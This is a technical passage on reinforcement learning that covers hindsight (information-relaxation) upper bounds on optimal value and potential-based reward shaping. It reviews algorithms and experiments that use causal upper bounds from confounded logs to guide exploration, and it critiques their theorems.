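The value of Γ has to come from outside the log, because every log these models can produce is also compatible with a Γ of 1, where the hidden factor has no influence. An analyst can check how far a recorded factor such as age shifts the odds, and judge whether an unrecorded one could plausibly shift them more. If the true Γ is larger than the assumed one, the bound may be too low.

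### Planning with hindsight

Another way to bound V* is to compute what a planner could earn if it knew the future. For example, suppose a newspaper seller can buy one paper each morning for 0.40 and sell it for 1 if a customer comes. An unsold paper is worthless. A customer comes on half of all days, and the seller records whether one comes even on days without a paper to sell. Buying earns 0.60 if a customer comes and loses 0.40 otherwise, so V* is 0.10 per day.

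A planner who reads the record can buy only on the good days and averages 0.30. That average is an upper bound on V*, because a planner with hindsight can copy any ordinary policy and sometimes do better. It is too high because a real seller doesn't know in the morning whether a customer will come.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed the standard way to reduce this excess, which charges the planner for using the future. Let w_h be the recorded randomness at step h, and z_h the penalty. The bound is

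$$V_1^*(s_1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(r_h(s_h,a_h,w_h)-z_h\big)\Big]$$

The penalty may depend on the future, but it must average zero for every policy that can't see the future. The optimal policy can't, so its average reward after the penalty is still V*, and the planner with hindsight does at least as well. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) uses the same zero-average condition for bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards.

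The ideal penalty is the amount by which a step turned out better than expected:

$$z_h=r_h(s_h,a_h,w_h)+V_{h+1}^*(s_{h+1})-Q_h^*(s_h,a_h)$$

Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves Q*_h(s_h, a_h) − V*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) at each step. Over a run, these terms add up to V*_1(s_1) plus the sum of Q*_h(s_h, a_h) − V*_h(s_h). Each term in that second sum is at most zero, and is zero when the action is optimal. Seeing the future therefore gives the planner no advantage, and its maximum is exactly V*_1(s_1) on every run.

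This penalty requires V*, the number the learner is trying to bound. *Information Relaxation and Dual Formulation of Controlled Markov Diffusions* (2013) therefore recommends penalties based on an approximate value function, and notes that they have worked well in pricing American options. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) also builds its penalties from estimates of Q*. An approximate penalty still gives a valid bound if it averages zero. In the newspaper example, the ideal penalty for buying is 0.50 on good days and −0.50 on bad ones. Even a rough guess of 0.30 and −0.30 lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.15.

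An existing upper bound can serve as the approximate value function. If a table U passes the Bellman test, the sum above, with U in place of V*, is at most U_1(s_1) on every run, so the hindsight calculation gives a bound at least as tight as U.

Each recorded run gives one maximum, and the final bound is the average of these maxima, so it needs only one error bar, however many states and actions there are. Penalties are optional, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reports that the version without a penalty is simple and can be quite effective in a ride-sharing model.

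The method needs much more than an ordinary log. The log must record the randomness itself, the learner must know what each action would have led to under that randomness, and the actions must not affect it. Customer demand may meet these conditions. The clinic's log doesn't meet them, because it shows how each patient responded to one drug but not how the same patient would have responded to the other.

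A penalty also requires correct probabilities. Suppose that customers actually come on 60% of days, so that V* is 0.20, but the seller keeps the penalty of 0.30 and −0.30. The penalty now averages 0.06 for a seller who buys every day, and the penalised bound is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is below V*. Without a penalty, the bound is 0.36, which is valid.

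## Using an upper bound as a potential in reward shaping

An upper bound can be far above V* and still help a learner that goes on to act and collect new data. One way to use the bound is reward shaping, which adds rewards during learning to steer the learner towards promising states.

Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of positions where each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back earns a net reward of 1, so a learner can collect reward forever by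 repeating those two moves.

Potential-based shaping gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. This removes the loophole because the learner loses the bonus when it moves back.

### The shaped reward

For a process with H steps, the shaped reward is

$$r'_h = r_h + \phi_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \phi_h(s_h), \qquad \phi_{H+1} = 0$$

With discounting and no fixed end, it is

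$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Reward Shaping* describes related work by Porteus from 1975 and credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending this result to potentials that vary over time.

The proof adds up the shaped rewards of one run. Each potential between the first state and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

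$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r'_h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h + \phi_{H+1}(s_{H+1}) - \phi_1(s_1)$$

The final potential is zero, and the potential of the first state doesn't depend on anything the learner does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. The same sum taken from a later state gives, for any policy π,

$$V'^{\pi}_h(s) = V^{\pi}_h(s) - \phi_h(s)$$

The ranking of policies stays the same, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. With discounting, the last term after N steps is γ^N Φ(s_N), which shrinks to zero as N grows if the potential is bounded.

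Ng and colleagues also proved that no other way of adding rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the transition probabilities could be anything. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of how shaping can fail when the final potential isn't zero. A learner in a state with potential 0 can enter either of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so when γ is 0.9 they are 900 and 109. The learner will prefer the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

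After the final move, there is no next move to subtract the final state's potential, so that potential stays in the total. Setting it to zero solves the problem. Leaving out the extra reward on the final move does not, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total. Grześ also sets the final potential to zero in runs that stop at a time limit. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

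The backward recursions in the earlier sections meet this condition automatically because they set the bound to 0 after the last step, but a bound for a process with no fixed end does not. If the running example's situation recurs forever, its bound stays at 9.8, so a program that stops each run after 100 steps would have to replace the bound with 0 at the end of each run.

Li and colleagues print the theorem with a slightly different formula, which uses φ_h for both states and requires φ_H to be zero. In a two-step process, this leaves φ_1(s_2) in the total reward, which depends on the first action and can change the optimal policy. Their algorithm correctly uses φ_{h+1} for the next state. The zero condition should also apply at step H + 1 instead of H, because a zero φ_H would be below V* wherever the last step can earn a positive reward.

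### Why an upper bound suits a learner that starts from zero

The theorem holds for any potential, so it gives no reason to prefer an upper bound. The reason lies in how the learner explores. After shaping, the optimal values are

$$V'^*_h(s) = V^*_h(s) - \phi_h(s), \qquad Q'^*_h(s,a) = Q^*_h(s,a) - \phi_h(s)$$

If φ is at least V* everywhere, none of the optimal action values under the shaped reward can be positive. A learner that starts by estimating every action's value as zero therefore has no estimates that are too low. It will keep trying actions until their results show that they are worse than estimated.

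A table satisfies the Bellman inequality exactly when using it as the potential makes the expected shaped reward zero or less for every state and action.

In the running example, 10,000 unconfounded decisions at each step gave a bound of 0.93 per step, or 1.86 in total. With this bound as the potential, the average shaped reward at the first step is 0.5 + 0.93 − 1.86 = −0.43 for a and 0.9 + 0.93 − 1.86 = −0.03 for b. The averages are the same at the second step. If a learner tries a first, its estimate for a will fall below zero and it will switch to b.

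Now suppose that the potential is too low, at 0.4 per step. For simplicity, assume that each drug always yields its mean reward. Then a yields a shaped reward of 0.1 and b yields 0.5. If a learner always picks the drug with the highest estimate and happens to try a first, the estimate for a rises above zero while the estimate for b stays at zero, so the learner never tries b. The shaping theorem still holds, since b is still the better drug, but the learner will not find this out.

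### Shaping and initial values

Wiewiora (2011) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. He compares a Q-learner that starts with the table Q_0 and receives shaped rewards to one that starts with Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives the original rewards.

Q-learning moves each estimate by a fraction of an error term, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. Suppose that the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, and write Δ for these changes. The first learner's error term is

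$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a)$$

Moving γΦ(s′) inside the maximum and grouping Φ(s) with Q_0(s, a) gives the second learner's error term. Neither table has changed at the start, so the same experience always changes both tables by the same amounts.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. These rules include greedy selection, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, ε-greedy, which does the same except for occasional random actions, and the usual softmax, which picks actions with higher estimates more often. With any of these rules, the two learners behave identically.

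Using an upper bound as a potential, with Q-values that start at zero, is therefore the same as starting an ordinary Q-learner at the upper bound. For a small table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly instead of using shaping. He also points out that when the learner has to find a goal, starting below the optimal values can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If the process is deterministic, optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time.

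Shaping is more convenient with a neural network, whose initial outputs are hard to set state by state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence doesn't extend to potentials that change during learning. Li and colleagues also use the potential to set exploration bonuses and cap estimates, which initial values alone would not do.

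### Differences between states and the overall level

Each shaped reward contains the difference between two potentials, so a bound can be far too high and still guide the learner well. Let x(s) be the amount by which the potential exceeds V*. For a learner that looks only one step ahead, without discounting, an action is worth

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] = Q^*(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[x(s')]$$

apart from the potential of the current state, which is the same for every action. If the expected excess is the same for every action, this learner already picks the best one. It also does so if the excess varies by less than the gap in Q* between the best action and the next best.

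The walking robot example has both kinds of potential. The table shows the robot at the start of the hallway and adds one invented bound for comparison.

| Potential | Unstable | Stable | Stable minus unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal value | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented closer upper bound | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Naive value, competent log | 10 | 10 | 0 |
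| Naive value, incompetent log | −23 | −42 | −19 |

The causal bound exceeds V* by 4 in both states, so its value for the stable state is higher than for the other by exactly the right amount. The invented bound is valid and much closer to V*, but it steers the robot away from the stable position. The naive value from the incompetent demonstrator's log does the same, much more strongly. None of these potentials changes which policy is optimal, but a misleading one gives the robot more to unlearn.

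The other published values for the causal bound, 7.6 and 9.3, rank the two states in the same order but differ by 1.7. That version of the bound also has the same value across the first few positions for a stable robot, so using it as a potential adds no reward for moving forward there.

The overall level of the potentials still affects the shaped rewards. With discounting, raising every potential by c lowers each shaped reward by (1 − γ)c. If γ is 0.99, an excess of 4 lowers each shaped reward by 0.04. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, a move to a better state earns a positive shaping reward only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current level. With the same γ, the required rise is about 0.05 from a level of 5 and 0.09 from a level of 9. Without discounting, a uniform excess cancels at every step except the last, where the full excess is subtracted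 from the reward.

An experiment by Müller and Kudenko shows how much the potential's level can matter even when the differences between states are all correct. They used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid where only reaching the goal earns a reward. With initial values of zero, the learner quickly found a good route, although its performance took many more steps to settle. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. The paper gives the best of the four initial values as 0.01, but its argument requires a value slightly below zero, so a minus sign is probably missing.

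By Wiewiora's equivalence, initializing Q-values at 1 with V* as the potential is the same as initializing them at zero with V* + 1 as the potential. V* + 1 is a valid upper bound and gives the exact differences in value between states, but it is very loose. If the goal earns 1, as in their definition of such tasks, no state can be worth more than 1, so V* + 1 is never lower than the trivial bound of 1. The failure is therefore a reason to cap an upper bound before using it as a potential, not to avoid upper bounds.

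### Admissible potentials in R-max

R-max gives rarely tried actions the highest possible value, so it is optimistic without any shaping. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine shaping with learners like R-max that build an explicit model of the process. They argue that R-max keeps its optimistic exploration if the potential is at least V* in every state. Such a potential is called admissible, a term from planning. *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model based RL* also requires the potential to be admissible and presents a way to learn one during training.

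Grześ disputes that admissibility is necessary. Consider a plan whose first poorly tried, or unknown, state comes after N steps. If V_max is the highest possible value, he finds that its shaped total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^N\big(V_{\max} + \Phi(s_N)\big) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel, and the potential of the starting state lowers every plan's total equally, so only the potential of the unknown state can affect the choice. If that potential is zero or more, the unknown state still appears to be worth at least V_max. R-max therefore stays optimistic even if the potential is below V*, provided it is zero in known final states. He attributes the stricter condition to a mistaken extra term in the earlier formula.

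The calculation is right for a learner that adds the potential to V_max, but adding them gives up most of the benefit of a good bound. Suppose V_max is 10 and the learner can move to a known state worth 5 or to one of two unknown states with potentials of 3 and 8. Ignoring discounting, the learner estimates the unknown states to be worth 13 and 18. The potential determines which one the learner explores first, but it can't rule out either.

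If the potential replaces V_max instead, the learner values the unknown states at 3 and 8 and can skip the first one. Skipping it does no harm as long as its true value is at most 5, the value of the known state. An admissible potential guarantees this because the true value can't exceed 3, but a potential that may lie below V* doesn't. The potential therefore has to be admissible if the learner uses it to skip states, but a ranking of the states is enough if it only sets the order of exploration.

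### When a pessimistic heuristic works better

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the opposite kind of guess. They point out that even with V* as the potential, an ordinary learner doesn't know that it could now look just one step ahead. It still tries to work out the long-term consequences of every action. Their method, HuRL, shortens the horizon as well as changing the reward. Given a guess h(s) at V*, called a heuristic, it uses

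$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

When λ is 1, this is the original problem. When λ is 0, the learner looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. HuRL starts with a lower λ and raises it as data come in.

A shorter horizon makes learning easier but introduces a bias if the heuristic is wrong. They bound this bias by

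$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*-h\big)(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h-\tilde V^*\big)(s_t)\Big]\right)$$

where Ṽ* is the optimal value of the changed problem. The first part is large if the heuristic is too low along the optimal policy's path. The second is large if it is too high in states that the learner's own policy π visits. Since π changes during learning, the second part is hard to control in advance.

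Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, the best action's reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least the heuristic value of the current state. This is the Bellman inequality in reverse. An improvable heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so the second part is at most zero. Pessimistic offline methods can produce such heuristics, and the first part is then small if the log covers the states the optimal policy visits.

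An example shows why the two approaches differ. Suppose a learner can move to state X, which is well logged and worth 5, or to state Y, which is rarely logged and worth 2. An upper bound might give 5 for X and 9 for Y. With this bound as the potential, moving to Y earns a large shaped reward at first, but later shaped rewards cancel this gain. As its estimate for Y falls, the learner returns to X. With HuRL and λ at 0, the later rewards don't count towards the choice, so the learner keeps moving to Y however badly it does there. A lower bound of 0 for Y would avoid this.

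So an upper bound suits a learner that keeps the full horizon and corrects its estimates through experience. If the learner instead uses the heuristic in place of later rewards, a pessimistic heuristic is a better fit, because until λ rises the learner can't correct errors, much like an offline learner.

HuRL doesn't strictly need a pessimistic heuristic, however. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the heuristic does not change the bias, so an upper bound that is 4 too high everywhere would work as well as V*. Bounds from real logs are rarely too high by the same amount everywhere. In the robot's appendix table, the stable robot's bound is 3.8 too high at the start but 6.1 too high two positions from the goal.

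Their ten-state chain example also shows that how a heuristic's values vary across states matters more than how large they are. A random policy has a lower value at the starting state than a short-sighted policy, but its value function is the better heuristic because it rises and falls with V*. When λ is 0.5, HuRL finds the optimal policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's.

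In tests on simulated robots, HuRL usually learned faster than soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control. Adding potential-based shaping to soft actor-critic made it perform worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic is sensitive to the change in reward scale, and that shaping didn't shorten its horizon. These results are a warning about shaping with neural networks, but they don't compare lower bounds with upper bounds. The heuristics were a hand-made distance to the goal and a regression on past returns. Cheng and colleagues also tuned HuRL's schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic.

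### Why shaping is not a safety constraint

Shaping is attractive because it preserves the optimal policy, but for the same reason it cannot make an unsafe task safe. If the optimal policy for the original reward is dangerous, it is still optimal after exact shaping, whatever the potential.

Li and colleagues test their method in grids where each step gives a reward of −0.1, and touching lava gives −1 and ends the run. Suppose a short route in such a grid saves eight steps, worth 0.8, but ends in lava 5% of the time. Its value is about 0.75 higher than the longer route's. Shaping subtracts the same number from both values, so the difference doesn't change.

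Giving the squares beside the lava a low potential would not penalize the short route overall, because the learner would lose reward on entering them but get it back on leaving. Giving the lava a very negative potential would discourage the learner, but lava ends the run, so this breaks the condition that the final potential is zero. It amounts to a larger penalty for touching lava, which changes the task.

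The potential does, however, affect which states the learner visits before it finds the optimal policy. In two of the lava grids, a strong wind leaves only one safe route for a learner that can't sense it. One of the logged demonstrators could sense the wind and crossed the risky area only when the air was still. Naive values from its log made the risky route look good, and learners that used them as potentials kept getting punished there. With the causal upper bound, the learner found the safe route efficiently.

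This is encouraging, but the reported measure is regret, which combines lava contacts with other losses such as extra steps, and the method does not limit contacts. An upper bound can also make early behaviour more dangerous. If careful demonstrators never went near the lava, the log has no data on the squares beside it, so a valid bound there must be high, and a potential based on that bound draws the learner towards those squares.

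The shaped reward makes the first accident very informative, but the learner gets this signal only after it has touched the lava. If it falls in from a square with a potential of 9, it receives −1 − 9 = −10 at once, because it loses the potential as well as receiving the penalty of −1.

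## How much exploration an upper bound saves

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a good bound can only help by letting the learner find them sooner. The usual measure of this is regret, the total reward lost while learning.

A learner that explores optimistically can use an upper bound to cap its value estimates, so that an untried option never looks better than the bound allows, and to shrink the exploration bonus for rarely tried actions. A standard bonus has to allow for any future value between 0 and H. If a bound shows that no next state is worth more than H/4, a bonus a quarter as large is enough. Because the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, the learner needs about a sixteenth as many tries for the same precision.

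### When someone supplies the estimate

The analysis of both uses goes back to *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, which assumes the bound is supplied rather than computed from data. The bound consists of an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value and a factor β such that V* is at most βṼ in every state. The paper's learner modifies UCBVI, a 2017 algorithm that repeats optimistic value iteration before every run, using transition counts from its own experience. The modified version scales the bonus with βṼ instead of H and caps each state's value at βṼ.

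Suppose V* is 6 at a junction in a maze. The room on the right has an estimate of 3, and β is 1.5, so its cap is 4.5. If moving right gives no immediate reward, it is worth at most 4.5, which is 1.5 less than V*. The learner may still go right at first, because the bonus for that move is added to the cap. As the bonus shrinks, the estimate for moving right falls below 6, and the learner stops visiting the room and everything it can reach only through that room.

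In general, an action is Δ-pseudosuboptimal if

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\tilde V(s')\big]+\Delta\;\le\;V^*(s)$$

The learner tries such an action at most about (βṼ_max/Δ)² times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over T runs, the leading term of the regret bound is then

$$H\,\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{S_{\text{rem}}\,A\,T}$$

where A is the number of actions and S_rem counts only the states that the learner can reach without taking a pseudosuboptimal action. If the estimate halves both βṼ_max and the number of remaining states, this term falls to about 35% of its original size.

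In tests on small mazes, the version with both changes had the lowest regret. Capping alone usually came second, ahead of bonus scaling alone and ordinary UCBVI. The gains were larger in a corridor where the learner started in the middle and could skip the half leading away from the goal than in a corridor with only one direction to explore. The estimates in these tests came from multiplying the true V* by a random factor in each state, so the results show how useful a good estimate is but not whether logged data can provide one.

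### Q-UCB Shaping step by step

Li and colleagues use their causal upper bound as the potential φ in Q-UCB Shaping. This algorithm is based on Q-UCB, a 2018 algorithm that updates a table of Q-values without estimating transition probabilities.

1. Set every Q-value to 0, and find φ_m, the largest potential of any state at any step.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest Q-value.
3. Let t be the number of times the learner has now taken this action in this state at this step. Compute the bonus c√(Hφ_m²L/t), where c is a constant and L is a logarithmic term.
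4. Add the change in potential to the observed reward.
5. Move the Q-value towards the sum of the shaped reward, the next state's current value and the bonus. The size of the move is a fraction (H + 1)/(H + t) of the difference.
6. Set the state's value to its highest Q-value or to φ_h(s), whichever is lower.

Ordinary Q-UCB starts every Q-value at H, caps values at H, and uses the bonus c√(H³L/t). The new bonus is therefore φ_m/H times the old one.

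Li and colleagues require the potential φ to satisfy V* ≤ φ ≤ H, a condition they call conservative optimism. The first inequality makes initializing the values at zero optimistic. The second keeps the bonus from exceeding that of ordinary Q-UCB.

Since φ_m is a maximum over all states and steps, one loose bound enlarges the bonus everywhere. Suppose a process has ten steps and every potential is at most 4, except for one possible starting state that never appears in the log and so gets the trivial bound of 10. That state makes the bonus 2.5 times as large for every action in every state, and reaching a given precision then takes 6.25 times as many tries. In the running example with confounding, φ_m is 1.96 and H is 2, so replacing H with φ_m shrinks the bonus by only 2%.

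The last step of the algorithm also caps values at φ. After shaping, the optimal value of a state is V* − φ, which is at most 0, so a cap of 0 is valid whatever the sign of φ. If φ is positive, the printed cap is looser than it should be, because a cap of φ in the shaped problem corresponds to a cap of 2φ in the original one. The printed cap can also be too low if φ is negative. For example, if V* and φ are both −0.5, the shaped optimal value is 0, but the cap is −0.5.

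### What the regret theorem guarantees

Let Δ_h(s, a) be the amount by which Q* for action a falls short of V* at step h, and let Δ(s, a) be the smallest such gap over all steps. Li and colleagues state that the expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathrm{Sub}}\frac{H^5L}{\Delta(s,a)}\;+\sum_{(s,a)\notin\mathrm{Sub}}\frac{H^6L}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

The H⁶ term matches a known bound for ordinary Q-UCB. The theorem therefore improves the bound by a factor of H for the pairs in Sub, which Li and colleagues call pseudo-suboptimal. These are meant to be the pairs that the learner soon stops trying because the potential shows they are bad.

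A pair belongs to Sub if, at some step,

$$r_h(s,a)-\phi_h(s)+2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_{h+1}(s')]+\Delta(s,a)\;<\;V_h^*(s)$$

For the proof to work, V* here has to be the optimal value of the shaped problem, because the proof compares it with estimates learned from shaped rewards. Writing that value as V*_h(s) − φ_h(s), with V* now in its original meaning, cancels φ_h(s) on both sides:

$$r_h(s,a)+2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_{h+1}(s')]+\Delta(s,a)\;<\;V_h^*(s)$$

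The factor of 2 comes from the loose cap, because φ enters once through the shaped reward and again through the cap on the next state's value.

This condition is very hard to meet. By definition, V*_h(s) equals r_h(s, a) + E[V*_{h+1}(s′)] + Δ_h(s, a), so the condition is the same as

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_{h+1}(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}^*(s')]\;<\;\Delta_h(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)$$

If rewards are never negative, the left side is at least 0. The right side is exactly 0 at the step where the gap is smallest, so the condition fails there. If every state belongs to a single step, there is no other step to consider, and Sub is empty even when the potential equals V*. (The main text also allows equality, but this adds only pairs after which every potential is zero, such as those at the last step.)

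When states recur at several steps, the condition can hold at some of them. But the regret proof limits the number of tries at every step, so it needs the condition to hold at every step. Under that requirement, Sub is always empty if the inequality is strict.

Only the second sum remains. The appendix by Li and colleagues gives this term as H⁴φ_m²L/Δ(s, a) before replacing φ_m with its limit H, so the guaranteed saving is a factor of (φ_m/H)². A potential that never exceeds H/2 reduces the bound to at most a quarter of its size, but one with even a single value near H barely reduces it.

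Two changes would make the set useful. Capping shaped values at 0 would remove the factor of 2. The condition could also use half the smallest gap instead of all of it, though this would make the limit on tries four times as large. The argument would then cover every pair for which the potential of the next state exceeds V* by less than half the gap, on average. In the running example without confounding, the potential at the second step is 0.93, and the gap for drug a is 0.4. At the first step, the published condition fails because 0.5 + 1.86 + 0.4 = 2.76 is greater than V*, which is 1.8. The changed condition holds because 0.5 + 0.93 + 0.2 = 1.63 is less than 1.8.

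### Four windy grids

Li and colleagues test the algorithm in four grid worlds. Wind pushes the agent whenever it tries to move, so a move to the right in a north wind ends one square lower than intended. The demonstrators can sense the wind, but the log doesn't record it and the learner can't sense it. The agent loses reward for steps and lava and gains 0.2 for a coin. Runs last at most 15 steps in the empty grid and 20 in the others.

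| Grid | Wind | Three logged demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% from each direction, 60% still | One uses the wind well, one does so half the time and otherwise acts at random, one is fully random |
| Lava, easy | 80% north, 20% still | One takes the safe route, one crosses the risky area in still air, one is fully random |
| Lava, hard | 70% north, 30% still | One takes the safe route, one collects coins beside the lava in still air, one is fully random |
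| Lava maze | Depends on position | One goes straight to the goal, one makes a detour for a coin, one only seeks a distant coin |

The main baselines are ordinary Q-UCB and three versions of Q-UCB Shaping that use the lowest, highest or average of the naive values across the logs as potentials. Li and colleagues average regret over three random seeds.

In the empty grid, the causal bound only matched the other shaping methods. Li and colleagues explain that a learner that can't sense the wind gains little extra information from the potential there. In the three lava grids, the causal bound gave the lowest regret. In the maze, two of the three coins are traps for such a learner, and naive potentials drew it towards those two.

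Li and colleagues also report the share of states in which each method ended with an optimal action. This comparison includes BCQ, a neural-network method that learns a policy from the logs alone, and a version of shaping that uses BCQ's values.

| Method | Empty | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal upper bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Lowest naive value | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
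| Highest naive value | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Average naive value | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| BCQ alone | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Shaping with BCQ values | 88% | 31% | 22% | 3% |
| Ordinary Q-UCB | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

BCQ's values were the best potential in the empty grid and the worst in all three lava grids. This is good evidence that confounding can ruin a potential that would otherwise work well.

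The near-total failure of ordinary Q-UCB is much weaker evidence about the causal bound. Ordinary Q-UCB assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it starts every estimate at 15 or 20, but no run in the empty grid can have a total reward above 0, because each step gives −0.1 and reaching the goal gives nothing. A fairer baseline would start from the trivial bound for these rewards. The other shaping methods are a better comparison, but each potential also determines its own bonus and caps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of guidance between states.

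These runs also do not test the theorem directly. Its proof assumes that potentials lie between 0 and φ_m, but optimal values in these grids can be negative. The experiments used one table of Q-values for all steps, while the theorem applies to a separate table for each step.

### Using the gap between two bounds

A large potential enlarges the bonus in Q-UCB Shaping even when all states are worth nearly the same, a problem that a lower bound solves. For instance, if every next state is worth between 8 and 9, φ_m is at least 9, although the values can differ by at most 1.

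In the online phase of envelope shaping, Reboul and Halconruy use both bounds from the log to set the bonus. The gap D(s) is the upper bound minus the lower bound in state s. The range R is the highest upper bound among all states at a step minus the lowest lower bound among them. With M(s) as the midpoint between the two bounds, the bonus after N tries is

$$b=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}+\frac{14\,R\,L}{3N},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[M(s')\big]}+\frac12\sqrt{\widehat{\mathbb{E}}\big[D(s')^2\big]}$$

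with a maximum of R. All quantities refer to the next step, and the learner estimates the variance and the average from its own transitions. Since V* is never more than D/2 from the midpoint, σ is at least the standard deviation of V* in the sample. As the gap closes, the midpoint approaches V*, and the formula approaches the bonus for a learner that knows the variance of V*.

Suppose an action has led equally often to two next states, one with bounds of 4 and 5 and the other with bounds of 5 and 6, and all other states at that step have bounds between 4 and 6. The midpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half the gap between each state's bounds adds 0.5, so σ is 1. The full range is 4 to 6, so R is 2. With L at 20 and 1,000 tries, the bonus is 0.47. If the learner knew only that values lie between 0 and 10, σ would be 5, R would be 10 and the bonus would be 2.35.

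The learner then runs optimistic value iteration with these bonuses and caps each action's estimate at its upper bound from the log. If an action's upper bound is below V*, the learner never takes that action, because the cap keeps its estimate below V* while optimism keeps the best action's estimate at V* or above. In the running example with 10,000 unconfounded decisions, the cap for starting with a is 1.44. If V* is 1.8, the learner never starts with a, even though V* isn't one of its inputs.

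Reboul and Halconruy call this version Q-shaping. They also analyse V-shaping, which caps only state values, as *Unpacking Reward Shaping* does. Under V-shaping, the learner may have to try a bad action before the action's estimated value falls far enough to rule it out. The proof limits this to at most 256(1 + R)²L/Δ² tries, where Δ is the margin by which the caps on the next states show the action's value to be below V*. With R = 2, L = 20 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is about 184,000 tries, whereas Q-shaping requires none if the action's own cap is below V*.

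Let n be the number of state-action pairs whose upper bound is at least V*, and S the number of states. Over T online runs, the regret of Q-shaping is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\tilde O\big(\sqrt{THn}+n+\sqrt T\big)+D_{\max}\,\tilde O\big(\sqrt{THn}+SHn+SH\sqrt T\big)$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and R_max and D_max are the largest range and gap. The proof has another factor of H on the terms with √T alone, which the printed theorem omits.

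With full coverage, D_max shrinks towards zero as the log grows, but R_max can't fall below the true spread of V* across states. The guarantee therefore eventually stops improving, although the algorithm may continue to improve. If the upper bounds on Q* were exact, the caps would force every estimate to equal Q* and the learner would make no mistakes, but the theorem's regret bound would still grow with √T.

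### The tabular experiments

Reboul and Halconruy first varied the size of the log in a process with ten steps, 30 states and three actions per state. Averaged over ten seeds, regret fell as the log grew and was well below that of ordinary UCBVI with Bernstein bonuses.

Their other tests vary the range of the reward, which only the last step earns. In one series the reward lies between 1 − x and 1, and in the other between x and x + 0.1. They use the 6,000 logged runs described earlier, followed by a million online runs, again with ten seeds. The baseline is UCBVI with Hoeffding bonuses. Throughout the first series, bonuses based on both bounds improved on the baseline. Bonuses based on the upper bound alone helped little when x was small, because a lower bound of zero does not reflect how similar the states' values are. In the second series, the advantage of using both bounds grew with x.

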